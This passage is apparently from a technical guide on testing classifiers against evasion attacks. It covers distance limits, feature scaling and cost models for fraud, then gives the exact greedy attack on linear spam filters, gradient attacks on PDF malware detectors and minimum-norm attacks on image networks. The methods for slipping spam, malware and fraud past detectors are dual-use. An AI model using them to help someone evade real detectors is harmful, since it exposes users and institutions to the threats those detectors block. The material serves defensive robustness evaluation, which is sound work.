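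On both datasets, the SVM with the ||w||_∞ penalty lost performance most slowly as the sparse attack grew stronger, which agrees with the theory. The octagonal SVM was reasonably secure and had many more zero weights. The size of the advantage may not carry over to a full-scale filter, because the training sets were small and the tuning procedure favored evenly spread weights.

Demontis and colleagues measured the evenness of the weights w as E = ||w||_1 / (n ||w||_∞), where n is the number of features. E is 0.25 for classifier A and 1 for classifier B. It was an unreliable guide to robustness for PDF files, where the octagonal SVM had less even weights than the standard SVM but resisted the attack better. They attribute this to E allowing for changes in both directions, while this attacker could only increase the counts. An attacker limited to increases can exploit only negative weights.

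They also modified a handwritten 9 to make the classifiers label it an 8. The image had 784 pixels, and the modification was limited to 2,000 in ℓ1 or 250 in ℓ2. On a grey scale from 0 to 255, the ℓ1 limit allows about eight pixels to change from black to white. The ℓ2 limit is too small to change one pixel that much, but it allows all 784 to shift by about nine grey levels. The sparse attack left obvious marks on the digit, while the dense attack only blurred it slightly. The ||w||_∞ and octagonal SVMs were more secure against the sparse attack, and the standard and elastic-net SVMs against the dense one. This example uses a single digit, so it adds little to the evidence from spam and PDF files.

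### How scaling changes the meaning of a limit

The ℓp distances count a one-unit change the same in every feature, so they depend on the units. Suppose the first feature in the example is a length in metres, and the designer converts it to centimetres. Its values become 100 times larger, so its weight must be divided by 100 to keep the predictions the same. Classifier A now has the weights (0.04, 0, 0, 0) and B has (0.02, 2, 2, 2). In ℓ1, the minimum evasion distance of A rises from 1 to 100, while that of B stays at 2. A is now the more robust classifier, although only the units have changed.

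Designers usually try to avoid this by standardising each feature. They subtract its mean μ_i and divide by its standard deviation s_i:

z_i = (x_i − μ_i) / s_i.

If each feature is standardised by its standard deviation s_i, an ℓ∞ limit of ε allows feature i to change by up to ε s_i in its original units. If incomes have a standard deviation of $40,000, then ε = 0.1 lets a borrower misstate income by up to $4,000. In a population where the standard deviation is $80,000, the same ε allows $8,000. Standardising makes the features statistically comparable, but greater variation in other borrowers' incomes does not make it easier for a borrower to invent income.

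Dividing by the range of each feature has a similar effect. *CaFA* (Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues, 2025), an attack system for tabular data, uses the distance max |δ_i / R_i|, where R_i is the range of feature i, usually with a limit of 1/30. If incomes range from zero to $1.2 million, this limit allows a change of $40,000. A single applicant with an income of $6 million would raise the allowance to $200,000 for everyone. Results in scaled units should therefore be reported with the scaling factors, or at least with the limits for the most important features in their original units.

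Categorical features also make it hard to set a distance limit. A switch between two one-hot categories is a distance of 2 in ℓ1, about 1.41 in ℓ2 and 1 in ℓ∞. An ℓ2 limit large enough for one switch also allows a standardised numerical feature to move by about 1.41 standard deviations, and any smaller limit rules out every switch. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) describes this as a choice between severely restricting changes to categories and allowing disproportionately large changes to other features.

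In *FraudBench*, Zeng and colleagues applied the same ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 to standardised numerical fields and one-hot categories. The table adds PR-AUC results for two sets of card payments to those for loans and online payments. All the results are for an undefended neural network under the unconstrained attack.

| Dataset | Unmodified | Attacked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-card payments (CCFD) | 0.683 | 0.598 | −12.5% |
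| Online payments (IEEE-CIS) | 0.433 | 0.075 | −82.6% |
| Loans (Lending Club) | 0.308 | 0.105 | −65.9% |
| Simulated card payments (Sparkov) | 0.626 | 0.005 | −99.1% |

These rows do not support a ranking from robust to fragile. The CCFD features are principal components, which are anonymised mixtures of the original fields, so a change of 0.1 in one of them does not correspond to anything a fraudster could do. The CCFD result is also very noisy. Only 0.17 per cent of the payments are fraudulent, and after subsampling and splitting, each test set contains about ten fraudulent payments. The standard deviation across runs was 0.189 without an attack and 0.262 with one, both larger than the drop.

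The Sparkov result probably depends heavily on the encoding. If the one-hot columns keep their values of 0 and 1, as the description of the preprocessing implies, an attack limited to 0.1 cannot switch a payment from one category to another. It can only make the payment nine-tenths one category and one-tenth another. When Zeng and colleagues repaired the categories after every step, the PR-AUC under attack was 0.440 instead of 0.005. Most of the original damage therefore seems to come from fractional categories, which no real payment has. The limit also excludes shopping in a different category, which a real fraudster can easily do.

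Zeng and colleagues describe ε = 0.1 as a first stress test in standardised feature space and caution that it is not a complete economic model of an attack's cost. They recommend that later work replace or supplement it with limits expressed in money or profit.

### Measuring the change in money

Kireev and colleagues had already proposed such a measure. They give every feature its own cost function and add up the costs:

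c(x, x') = Σ c_i(x_i, x'_i).

This generalises the cost-weighted distance. The cost of a change need not be proportional to its size, and an increase can cost more than the corresponding decrease. For categorical features, the designer sets a cost for each switch between categories, without having to invent a numerical distance between them.

For the IEEE-CIS payments, Kireev and colleagues assumed that a fraudster pays $0.10 to disguise the device, $0.20 to use a different email domain and $20 to obtain another type of card. They attacked three kinds of model and averaged the results over the payments the models had originally classified correctly. With a spending limit of $10 per payment, 45.3 per cent of the attacks succeeded, and with a limit of $30, 56.6 per cent did.

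These prices make the result easy to interpret. Changing both the device and the email domain costs 30 cents, and every other change costs at least $20, so the fraudster achieves the first 45.3 per cent for at most 30 cents each. The Hamming distance would hide this, because a limit of one change would allow the fraudster to buy a new card for $20 but not to change both the device and the email domain for 30 cents.

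Costs can also be far from linear. In their loan example, Kireev and colleagues consider credit piggybacking, in which an applicant pays someone with a good credit history to share a credit account. They assume that each such deal costs $10,000 and moves a credit score halfway to its maximum of 1, which gives

c(x, x') = 10,000 × log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x')).

In Kireev and colleagues' cost model, raising a credit score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large in ℓ1 distance. They acknowledge that the model is not fully realistic, because only the credit agencies know how they calculate the scores.

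The main weakness of this approach is that the prices are uncertain. Kireev and colleagues took some from criminal marketplaces and estimated others as illustrations, such as $1,000 for a forged diploma. Prices also change. However, the designer does not need exact figures. If the assumed costs are lower than the real ones, the simulated fraudster can afford every attack that the real fraudster can, so a classifier that withstands the strongest simulated attack will also withstand the real one. The drawback of assuming low costs is that a classifier may fail the test because of attacks that nobody could afford.

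Ben-Tov and colleagues object that hand-set weights for the difficulty of changing each feature don't carry over from one application to another, so their attack doesn't use them. It first limits the largest change relative to each feature's range, then tries to alter as few features as possible. The first measure represents how much effort the attacker puts into each feature, and the second represents how many different kinds of effort the attack requires. In their experiments, the successful attacks that obeyed the data rules altered 15 to 30 per cent of the features on average.

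They also tested whether these distances correspond to real effort. They collected 11 phishing websites that their detector had caught and tried to edit the pages and web addresses by hand to match the vectors that the attack proposed. They succeeded for up to six of the 11 sites (about 55 per cent), and the edited pages looked the same as before. The limit on relative change kept edits to a web address to a few characters, whereas a drastic change might have required a new domain. Altering few features spared them rewriting several interdependent parts of a page. This supports the two measures as stand-ins for effort, but the sample is very small and the researchers judged the effort themselves.

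The weights in a distance can measure something other than the attacker's effort. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes LowProFool, an attack by Ballet and colleagues that gives a higher weight to features that experts consider important. The attack therefore concentrates its changes on features that an expert is less likely to check. A designer could use such weights if people review the records, but they would be misleading as measures of effort, because a feature's importance doesn't determine whether an attacker can change it easily, or at all.

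### Visible change in images

Many researchers use a small ℓp distance to stand for an image change that people can't see. The standard objection is that ℓp distance is not the same as perceptual similarity. Puccetti, Zoppi and Ceccarelli, in *On Attacks (Dis)Similarities to Test Adversarial Defense*, point out that these norms ignore where the pixels are. The same changes give the same distance whether they are scattered across a textured background or gathered into a patch on a plain wall, although the patch is likely to be easier to see. Conversely, moving a picture sideways by one pixel can produce a large ℓ2 distance, though hardly anyone would notice.

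One argument for ℓp norms is that they are precise and comparable. Two laboratories that use the same norm and ε on the same pixel scale allow the same modified images, and anyone can check whether an image is allowed. A perceptual measure depends on a model of human vision, which may be wrong.

Replacing or supplementing the norms has not solved the problem so far. Puccetti and colleagues ran 12 attacks in many configurations on 100 small colour images, producing 22,200 modified images for each of two networks. They measured every image with the four norms, counting ℓ0 as one, and eight measures of image quality. They hoped to find groups of attacks that changed images in similar ways and had similar success, so that a designer could test one attack from each group. Only a few closely related attacks formed groups, and they advise against shortening the list of attacks on this basis.

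Their sample data also show a practical flaw in the Hamming distance. JSMA is an attack that selects which features to alter, while PGD adjusts all values in small steps. Yet the Hamming distance is 3,072 for the sample image from each attack, meaning that every one of the image's 3,072 colour values changed. The effective support, ||δ||_1² / ||δ||_2², is more informative. It equals k if the attack changes k values by the same amount. Calculated from the listed ℓ1 and ℓ2 distances, it is about 49 for JSMA and 2,700 for PGD. Tiny differences, perhaps from rounding, probably account for the rest of JSMA's Hamming distance. With real-valued features, the designer should therefore ignore changes below some small threshold before counting.

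An ℓ1 limit restricts the total change to an image, but the attack can concentrate that change in a few conspicuous pixels or spread it thinly. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) studied this choice in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* They kept the total limit and added a cap on the change to each colour value, which they lowered step by step from the full brightness range to 2/255 of it. They ran three established ℓ1 attacks on six combinations of dataset and ordinary image classifier, 18 settings in all. For each setting, they chose the tightest cap that preserved at least 95 per cent of the attack's original success rate.

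A cap of 32/255 or less was enough in all 18 settings. At the chosen caps, the attacks kept a median of 97 per cent of their success, the largest change to any value fell by a median of 80 per cent, and the effective support nearly tripled. In one setting with ImageNet photographs, a cap of 4/255 reduced the success rate only from 89.0 to 85.0 per cent. Two learned measures of perceptual difference, LPIPS and DISTS, fell by 68 and 62 per cent in that setting. Shirian and colleagues did not test human viewers, so these results suggest but do not prove that the changes were less visible.

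The linear example helps to explain why a cap can hinder the attacker so little. With a cap of 0.5 per feature, the attacker can still evade classifier B at an ℓ1 distance of 2 by changing all four features by 0.5. The same cap protects classifier A completely, because only its first feature matters and the attacker needs to change it by 1. Some networks trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks behaved more like A, because one of the attacks needed the full range to keep 95 per cent of its success. This would fit the pairing of ℓ∞ attacks with the ||w||_1 penalty, which concentrates weight on few features. But the evidence is mixed, because another attack on the same networks tolerated a cap.

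A designer who wants an ℓ1 limit to stand for low visibility should therefore also cap the individual changes, and the attack must apply the cap during its search. When Shirian and colleagues ran an uncapped attack and trimmed the largest changes afterwards, it succeeded for 46.7 per cent of images on one network, compared with 92.2 per cent when the same attack applied the cap from the start.

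## Building the attack function for the classifier under test

Once the designer has settled the scenario and the distance, the attack function A(x) is the solution of an optimisation problem. For a malicious sample x, the attacker wants to

minimise g(x') subject to d(x, x') ≤ d_MAX and x' ∈ F(x),

where F(x) is the set of vectors that the scenario lets the attacker reach from x. For a linear filter with yes-or-no features, a short procedure gives the exact answer. For a neural network, the designer has to search for a good answer, and a poor search makes the classifier look more robust than it is.

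### The lowest score or the nearest evading sample

The designer could instead look for the nearest evading sample:

minimise d(x, x') subject to g(x') < 0 and x' ∈ F(x).

The distance from x to the nearest evading sample is the minimum evasion distance d_min(x). Finding that sample and minimizing the score within d_MAX, if both are solved exactly, give the same answer about which samples can evade, because x can evade within d_MAX exactly when d_min(x) ≤ d_MAX. However, the attacker submits a sample just across the decision boundary in the first case, and one moved the full distance d_MAX to get the lowest possible score in the second.

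Biggio, Corona and colleagues argue in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013) that the attacker should seek the lowest classifier score. A slight change in the decision threshold catches a sample that has only just crossed the boundary, so a sensible attacker tries to make the classifier confidently wrong. This also leaves a margin for error if the attacker knows the weights only roughly. The designer needs to simulate this attack whenever the performance measure covers several thresholds, as the area under the ROC curve does, because a sample that barely passes at one threshold fails at a stricter one.

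The nearest evading sample is more useful for targeted attacks, and finding it also saves work. At a fixed threshold, the FN rate at strength d_MAX is the share of malicious samples with d_min(x) ≤ d_MAX, so computing d_min(x) once per sample gives the whole robustness curve.

Some attacks replace the constraint with a penalty. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) approximates the nearest evading sample by minimising c||r||₂ + L, where r is the modification and L is a loss that falls as the classifier's output moves towards the wrong label. It then averages the distances over the training points to get one figure for the classifier. If c is too large, the search keeps r too small to change the label, and if c is too small, the search makes r larger than necessary.

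### The exact attack on a linear filter

In 2010, Biggio and colleagues described an attack on a basic spam filter with a linear score and binary features. The attacker may change up to n_MAX features.

1. After training, sort the features by the absolute value of their weights, largest first.
2. Set x' = x and the number of changes n_mod = 0.
3. Go through the features in this order while n_mod < n_MAX. If a feature is 1 and its weight is positive, set it to 0. If it is 0 and its weight is negative, set it to 1. Add one to n_mod after each change, and leave all other features alone.
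4. Return x'.

The listing in the paper continues while n_mod ≤ n_MAX, which permits one change too many, so step 3 uses a strict inequality.

Biggio and colleagues state without proof that the attack is optimal. A short proof follows. Changing feature i lowers the score by r_i, where r_i = w_i if x_i = 1 and r_i = −w_i if x_i = 0. Because the score is a sum, the effects of several changes add up. The best set of at most n_MAX changes therefore consists of those with the largest positive r_i. The procedure selects exactly this set, because it skips every feature whose r_i is not positive, and r_i equals |w_i| for the rest.

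The best k changes are therefore always the first k changes of a longer run. For this classifier, one pass through the features solves both optimisation problems. It gives the attack at every strength, and d_min(x) is the number of changes at which the score first drops below zero.

In this example, a filter has weights w = (3, 2, −2.5, −1, 0.5) and w_0 = −1.5. The spam email x = (1, 1, 0, 0, 1) has a score of 3 + 2 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 4. The table compares the optimal attacker with one who tries the features in the reverse order.

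| Changes made | Optimal order | Score | Reverse order | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4 | – | 4 |
| 1 | Hide word 1 | 1 | Hide word 5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | Insert word 3 | −1.5 | Insert word 4 | 2.5 |
| 3 | Hide word 2 | −3.5 | Hide word 2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | Insert word 4 | −4.5 | Insert word 3 | −2 |
| 5 | Hide word 5 | −5 | Hide word 1 | −5 |

The optimal attacker needs two changes to evade the filter. With the faulty loop test, the program would make both at n_MAX = 1 and wrongly report that the email evades the filter at that strength. It would also make one change at n_MAX = 0, so a first point that differs from the ordinary test result reveals this error.

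The example also shows why an attacker might want to do more than barely pass the filter. If the designer raises w_0 by 2, the email with two changes scores 0.5 and is caught, but the email with three changes scores −1.5 and still passes.

The proof still holds if the scenario rules out some changes, because the attacker skips them. It fails if changes use up different amounts of the attacker's limit. Suppose the limit is 4 units, and one change uses 3 units and lowers the score by 5, while two others each use 2 units and lower it by 3. Starting with the change that lowers the score most per unit gives a reduction of 5, but the other two together give 6. Choosing the best set of changes is then a knapsack problem, which the designer can solve exactly for small examples by dynamic programming if each change uses a whole number of units. The proof also fails when one edit changes several features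 at once, because the changes are not independent.

### Simulating an attacker who knows less

The attacker in the last columns of the table has the same strength and permitted changes as the optimal attacker, but needs four changes instead of two. Reversing the order is an extreme case. If the attacker picks the order at random, two changes are enough in 30 per cent of cases and three are enough in 80 per cent, and the average number needed is 2.9.

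In 2010, Biggio and colleagues simulated limited knowledge by changing the order of the sorted list of features and running the same procedure on it. They either swapped n/2 randomly chosen pairs of features, where n is the total number of features, or shuffled the whole list. On the TREC emails, causing the same damage took fewer than 20 changes with the correct order, more than 60 with the partly shuffled order and more than 400 with the random order.

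They do not say whether a feature can belong to more than one swapped pair. If it can, a feature escapes all n/2 swaps with probability (1 − 2/n)^(n/2), or about 37 per cent for a large vocabulary. Roughly a third of the best words then stay in their correct places for the attacker, which fits the roughly threefold increase in changes. If the pairs never overlapped, every feature would move and hardly any of the original order would remain.

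The random version still assumes that the attacker knows whether each word indicates spam or legitimate mail, though not which words matter most. Step 3 checks the sign of each weight, so the attacker never inserts a spam word or hides a harmless one. An attacker could plausibly know the signs for "viagra" and "meeting", but is less likely to know them for the thousands of neutral words in a vocabulary of 20,000. An attacker who also guessed the signs would waste changes and sometimes raise the score.

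Shuffling is quick, but no real attacker has a shuffled list, and it is hard to decide how much shuffling corresponds to a given level of ignorance. A surrogate classifier is a more concrete model. In the limited-knowledge scenario of Biggio and colleagues, the attacker knows the features and the type of classifier but not its training data or parameters. The attacker collects n_q samples from the same source, submits them to the real classifier, and trains a substitute on the labels it returns. They then minimise the substitute's score ĝ(x') instead of g(x'), under the same constraints.

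The designer runs the attack against the surrogate but must measure its success on the real classifier. The number n_q now measures the attacker's knowledge, and the designer can compare it with how many labelled samples an attacker could plausibly obtain. If the real classifier gives no feedback, the attacker can train the surrogate on the true labels instead.

### Following the gradient

When the score isn't linear, the effect of one change depends on the others, and no fixed order of features is best. The attack by Biggio and colleagues instead uses the gradient of the score, the vector ∇g(x) that points in the direction of steepest increase. The designer chooses a step size t and a small constant ε, which here is a stopping tolerance, not an attack strength. Let F be the function to minimise, which for now is g, or ĝ if the attacker has only a surrogate.

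1. Start at the unmodified sample x.
2. Compute the gradient of F at the current point and scale it to length 1.
3. Move a distance t in the opposite direction.
4. If the new point is more than d_MAX from x, project it back onto the limit. In ℓ2, this means shrinking the total modification δ to δ × d_MAX / ||δ||₂.
5. Stop when a step lowers F by less than ε. Otherwise return to step 2.

The stopping test in the paper has a sign error. It compares the new value minus the old one with ε, but that difference is negative after any improvement, so the attack would stop at the first step that improves the value.

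The gradient is easy to compute for many classifiers. For a linear one, it is the weight vector w at every point. An SVM with a kernel has the score g(x) = Σ α_i y_i k(x, x_i) + b, where the x_i are training samples and k measures similarity, so its gradient is Σ α_i y_i ∇k(x, x_i). With the common radial basis function (RBF) kernel, k(x, x_i) = exp(−γ||x − x_i||²) and

∇k(x, x_i) = −2γ exp(−γ||x − x_i||²) (x − x_i).

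The factor exp(−γ||x − x_i||²) is almost zero far from the training samples, so the score is nearly flat there. Neural networks have a similar problem. If the output is s = 1/(1 + e^(−h)), where h is the weighted sum of the last hidden layer, the gradient of s contains the factor s(1 − s). This factor is 0.25 at h = 0, where s = 0.5, but only 0.0025 at h = 6, where s ≈ 0.998 and the sample is clearly classified as malicious.

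A one-dimensional example shows how this stops an attack. Let

g(x) = 1 − 2 exp(−(x − 3)²),

so the classifier accepts only values near 3 as legitimate. A malicious sample at x = 0 has a score of 0.9998 and has to reach about 2.17 to evade. With t = 0.5 and ε = 0.01, the first step lowers the score by only 0.004. The attack stops at x = 0.5 and reports a failure, although an evading sample exists.

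Biggio and colleagues add a term that draws the attack towards known legitimate samples:

F(x') = ĝ(x') − (λ/n) Σ k((x' − x_i)/h).

The sum runs over n legitimate samples x_i and estimates how common legitimate samples are near x'. The kernel k falls with distance, h sets its width, and λ sets the weight of the term. Suppose the attacker in the example knows one legitimate sample at 3 and uses λ = 1, h = 2 and k = exp(−|x' − 3|/2). The first step now lowers F by 0.067, and the attack continues, crossing the boundary at its fifth step.

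The density term also keeps the attack near real legitimate samples, where the surrogate and the real classifier are more likely to agree. In regions without training data, a classifier's score can be almost anything, so the surrogate may label an unusual vector legitimate when the real classifier does not. However, with the density term the attack no longer follows the steepest descent of the score, so it may need more changes to lower the score by the same amount.

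Biggio and colleagues show both effects by altering a handwritten 3 so that a linear SVM classifies it as a 7. Without the density term, the score falls quickly and the final image barely resembles a 7. Adding the term slows the fall and makes the image look like a mixture of both digits.

If the features are counts or yes-or-no values, a gradient step usually leads to a vector that no object can have. Testing every neighbouring valid vector would require many evaluations of the classifier. Biggio and colleagues therefore choose the neighbour whose change best matches the downhill direction, provided that F decreases. When the attacker can only add keywords to a file, the attack adds one keyword at a time, each time choosing the one with the most negative gradient component.

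### The attack on PDF malware detectors

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on detectors of malicious PDF files. As in the later PDF tests by Demontis and colleagues, the features were counts of keywords, such as /OpenAction or /Comment, and the attacker could only increase them, so x' ≥ x in every feature. Adding objects is easy because the PDF format lets anyone append a new version of a document to the old one. The distance was ℓ1, so d_MAX was the number of keywords the attacker could add. It ranged from 0 to 50.

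Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious files from the Contagio collection and 500 legitimate ones from the web. They split the files at random into training and test sets of 500 each, repeated this five times and averaged the results. Each training set yielded about 100 keywords, and they capped every keyword count at 100 to limit the effect of unusual files. The targets were linear SVMs, SVMs with an RBF kernel and neural networks with one hidden layer of 5 or 20 units.

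The experiments covered an attacker with perfect knowledge and one with limited knowledge. The attacker with limited knowledge trained a surrogate on n_q = 100 files labelled by the real detector, a fifth as many as the detector was trained on. The outcomes were averaged over five surrogates per detector. The attack was run without the density term and then with it, using λ = 500, h = 10 and the 50 nearest legitimate files to estimate the density. The results are false negative rates at a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent.

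Without the density term, the attacker with perfect knowledge almost always evaded the linear SVM after adding 5 to 10 keywords, regardless of how strongly the SVM was regularised. Since the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere, the attack kept adding the most useful keyword, which was usually /Linearized. Each keyword's count was capped at 100 and the attack made at most 50 additions, so it moved to a second keyword only if the first was already common in the file.

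Without the density term, the RBF SVM was harder to evade than the linear one. The attack on the neural networks stopped after a few steps for most malicious files because the networks' output was nearly flat, which made them seem much more robust than either SVM. Adding the density term let the attack evade the networks far more often, under both perfect and limited knowledge. It also clearly raised the success rate against the RBF SVM with γ = 1 when the attacker had perfect knowledge. Only the linear SVM became harder to evade, because the direct route was already the best one.

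A designer who had run only the first version would have chosen the neural network for the wrong reason. A fair comparison uses the strongest attack available against each classifier, even if the settings differ. For the networks, the designer could also have minimised h instead of s. Both rank the files identically, but h does not flatten out at the last layer. The hidden units can still cause flat regions.

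Limiting the attacker's knowledge protected the detectors very little. Without the density term, the attacker with a surrogate succeeded only slightly less often than the one with perfect knowledge. But the surrogate data may have been unusually good, because the attacker drew them from the same test set as the files under attack. Training the surrogates on true labels gave similar results, since the detectors classified almost all the unmodified files correctly.

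The FN rates depend on very few legitimate files. Each test set contained about 250, so an FP rate of 0.5 per cent corresponds to one or two of them, and an unusual file could move the threshold noticeably. The attack also changed feature vectors rather than actual files. Biggio and colleagues consider the real edits straightforward, for example inserting comments to raise the /Comment count, but if an edit also changed other features, those changes would count towards the limit of 50.

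### Deep networks and decision trees

With more than two classes, the designer can define g as the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. A sample evades when g is negative, and the same two optimisation problems apply.

A fixed-budget attack on a deep network addresses the first problem. PGD, the standard example, is similar to the gradient attack above. In ℓ∞, each step moves every input value by the same small amount in whichever direction lowers g, then clips any value that has moved more than ε from the original back to that limit. The attack can use its whole budget even when a much smaller change would be enough, so its result is success or failure at that budget, not a distance.

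A minimum-norm attack searches for the nearest evading sample. One way to do this is to adjust the distance limit during the search, as *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) does with a modified version of PGD. The attack estimates the initial limit with a formula much like |g(x)| / ||w||_q for a linear classifier, but with ∇g(x) in place of w. Whenever the current point evades, the attack shrinks the limit to around the best distance found so far; otherwise it lets the limit grow. It keeps the closest evading point and makes smaller adjustments as the search continues.

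The result is an upper bound on d_min(x). If the attack finds an evading sample at distance 2, then d_min(x) is at most 2, but the attack may have missed a closer one.

Siedel, Gupta and Morozov (2024), in *A Practical Approach to Evaluating the Adversarial Distance for Machine Learning Classifiers*, show why measuring the distance can be worth the extra work. They compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour images. Under an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.031), the first classified no images correctly and the second 1.4 per cent, so they looked equally weak. But the mean distance needed to fool them was 0.0052 for the first and 0.0102 for the second, so the budget was too large to show the difference between them.

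Decision trees need other methods. A tree compares features with thresholds, and its score can change only when a feature crosses one of them. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so a gradient attack cannot start. Biggio and colleagues suggest search heuristics similar to their density term but leave them to future work.

Each leaf of a single tree corresponds to a range of values for each feature, so the designer can find the exact answer by computing the distance from x to every legitimate leaf the attacker can reach and taking the smallest. Suppose a tree flags emails with more than three links from a domain less than 30 days old. A spammer with five links and a ten-day-old domain can drop two links or wait 20 days, and which change is smaller depends on the chosen distance. In a forest, the leaves of different trees overlap to form regions, and the number of regions grows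 too fast with the number of trees for this method to work.

The designer can also attack a forest through a surrogate with a usable gradient, or with a method that needs only the classifier's output, such as HopSkipJump, one of the attacks that Siedel and colleagues tested. A greedy search that tries each change on its own and keeps the best is simple, but it can get stuck when two changes work only in combination, so the forest may still be easy to evade when the search fails.

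### How far attacks miss the minimum

Siedel and colleagues tested attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library, and found that several estimated the distance poorly. The library's versions of PGD and AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks, kept going after the label changed and used the full budget, so Siedel and colleagues left them out. In ℓ∞, DeepFool and NewtonFool often returned large distances, although both were designed to find small changes. This may be due to the library's code rather than the methods.

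Siedel and colleagues' own attack takes small PGD steps, checks the label after each one, and stops as soon as the label changes. The step size determines how accurately the attack measures the distance. In the one-dimensional example above, steps of 0.5 give a distance of 2.5 and steps of 0.1 give 2.2, while the true minimum is 2.17. For images, the smallest step between real pixel values is 1/255, about 0.0039, which is too coarse when the average distance is 0.0052. Siedel and colleagues used steps of 0.0003 and accepted the longer running time.

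Siedel and colleagues ran two attacks on each image and kept the smaller distance, because no attack was best for every norm and image. On a sample of 20 images, their stepwise attack gave the smallest average distance in ℓ∞, but HopSkipJump found smaller changes for some images. The Carlini–Wagner attack gave the smallest distances in ℓ2 but took about 40 times as long. In ℓ1, the EAD attack was clearly better on almost every image.

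They also tried to bound the distance from below with CLEVER, a method that samples gradients around an image to estimate a radius within which no evading sample exists. For one of the networks, 54 per cent of these ℓ∞ radii were larger than the distance at which an attack had already succeeded, so those estimates were certainly wrong. A designer who needs a reliable lower bound has to use a verification method that proves the bound.

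Scionis and colleagues measured the shortfall on a larger scale, with 30 networks trained to resist attacks and 1,000 images for each. They ran a pool of minimum-norm attacks and recorded the smallest distance any of them found for each image. They then selected combinations of attacks that came close to these distances with a total of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the network. They chose the combinations on 17 networks and tested them on the other 13.

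At AutoAttack's usual budgets, the largest combination did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 test networks in ℓ2 and on 10 of 13 in ℓ1. In ℓ2, one ImageNet network's accuracy was 20.3 per cent under AutoAttack and 15.5 per cent under the combination. AutoAttack was slightly ahead in ℓ∞, where the combination matched or beat it on five of the 13 networks and on average left accuracy 0.2 percentage points higher than AutoAttack did.

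The combinations did better when Scionis and colleagues compared whole robustness curves, matching or beating AutoAttack on all 13 networks in ℓ1, 12 in ℓ2 and 10 in ℓ∞. This comparison is less direct because AutoAttack gives a result for only one budget at a time, so they ran it at ten budgets per network and joined the points with straight lines.

The record comes from the same pool of attacks, so a weakness they all share would not show up. All of them rely on gradients, and Scionis and colleagues warn that these attacks do not faithfully test networks that obscure their gradients or contain parts without gradients.

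### Checking for a weak attack

With perfect knowledge and the best attack, the FN rate at a fixed threshold can't fall as d_MAX grows, because every modification possible at one strength is also possible at a higher one. If the measured rate does fall, the search has missed evading samples at the higher strength that it found at the lower one. The designer should check for such dips before carrying the best result for each sample forward to higher strengths, because that step removes the dips without improving the search.

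Checking for dips can't expose a poor minimum-norm attack, because a curve computed from minimum distances counts how many distances lie below each value and so can never dip. With a surrogate, a dip may be genuine, because an attacker who pushes ĝ further down can end up in a region where the real classifier disagrees with the surrogate.

If nothing limits the attacker, the attack can replace the malicious sample with a copy of a legitimate one that the classifier accepts, so any remaining failure is due to the attack. Siedel and colleagues found no evading sample for 4 per cent of images on their most robust network, even after raising the limit to 10,000 steps, and they attribute this to the network's robustness. It is much more likely that the attacks got stuck, because at the stated ℓ2 step size of 0.005, 10,000 steps add up to a distance of 50. The average adversarial distance on this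 network was 1.8, and two images of this format can be at most √3072, or about 55, apart.

This check works only if F(x) contains an evading vector. No such vector exists for the toy filter's email when the spammer can only insert words. For PDF files, the designer would have to find an accepted vector in which every keyword appears at least as often as in the malicious file.

**Improvement with more steps or restarts.** The designer should rerun the attack with more and smaller steps, and from several random starting points, keeping the best result for each sample. If the FN rate rises, the first attack was too weak. For one CIFAR-10 network in the study by Scionis and colleagues, accuracy under the ℓ1 attack fell from 7.0 to 4.9 and then 4.4 per cent as the number of queries rose from 4,000 to 12,000. For another network, accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack stayed at 67.8 per cent throughout.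 Restarts were particularly useful, and in the largest ℓ1 combination the selection procedure spent 9,300 of the 12,000 queries on them.

An attack's result can be stable and still be wrong, so the designer should try at least one attack that works in another way. One attack on the PDF networks, for example, stopped in a flat region of its objective. More steps with the same settings would have helped little, but a different objective made a large difference.

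It also helps to test the attack code on a problem with a known answer. On a linear filter with yes-or-no features, a gradient attack should reach the same scores as the exact procedure at every strength. For other classifiers, the designer can check small strengths by exhaustive search on a sample of emails. This is feasible because with 200 yes-or-no features there are only 20,100 ways to change one or two of them. If the search gets an email past the filter and the attack does not, the attack has missed a solution that exists.

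## Choosing the range of attack strengths

After building and checking the attack function, the designer must choose the values of d_MAX at which to run it. The lowest value is zero. The highest can be based on the attacker's means, the sample's function, the sample's true label, the distance between the classes, the point at which the candidates fail, or a benchmark's convention. These six criteria often give very different maximum values.

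### Why one strength is not enough

The best classifier at one attack strength may not be the best at another. *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios* (2020) gives an example. Its method divides the features among the trees of an ensemble, and a parameter b controls the division. These are the accuracies of 50-tree ensembles on a breast cancer dataset when an attacker may change zero, one or two features.

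| Features changed | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.969 | 0.969 | 0.954 |
| 1 | 0.902 | 0.938 | 0.943 |
| 2 | 0.628 | 0.871 | 0.892 |

A designer who tests only unmodified samples would choose b = 1 or b = 2, and one who tests only at an attack strength of two changes would choose b = 4. The accuracies change in steps of about 0.005, which suggests a test set of about 200 samples. If so, b = 1 correctly classifies about three more samples than b = 4 without an attack, but about 50 fewer at two changes.

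The range starts at zero to measure how much accuracy a defence loses when nobody attacks. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and colleagues (2012), in *Adversarial Support Vector Machine Learning*, trained SVMs to withstand an assumed attack and tested them on web spam. The simulated attacker moved each malicious sample a fraction f of the way towards a randomly chosen legitimate one. The table gives the accuracy of a standard SVM, an SVM trained for a moderate attack and an SVM trained for an extreme attack.

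| f | Standard SVM | Trained for moderate attack | Trained for extreme attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.874 | 0.684 | 0.606 |
| 0.3 | 0.769 | 0.649 | 0.606 |
| 0.5 | 0.644 | 0.617 | 0.606 |
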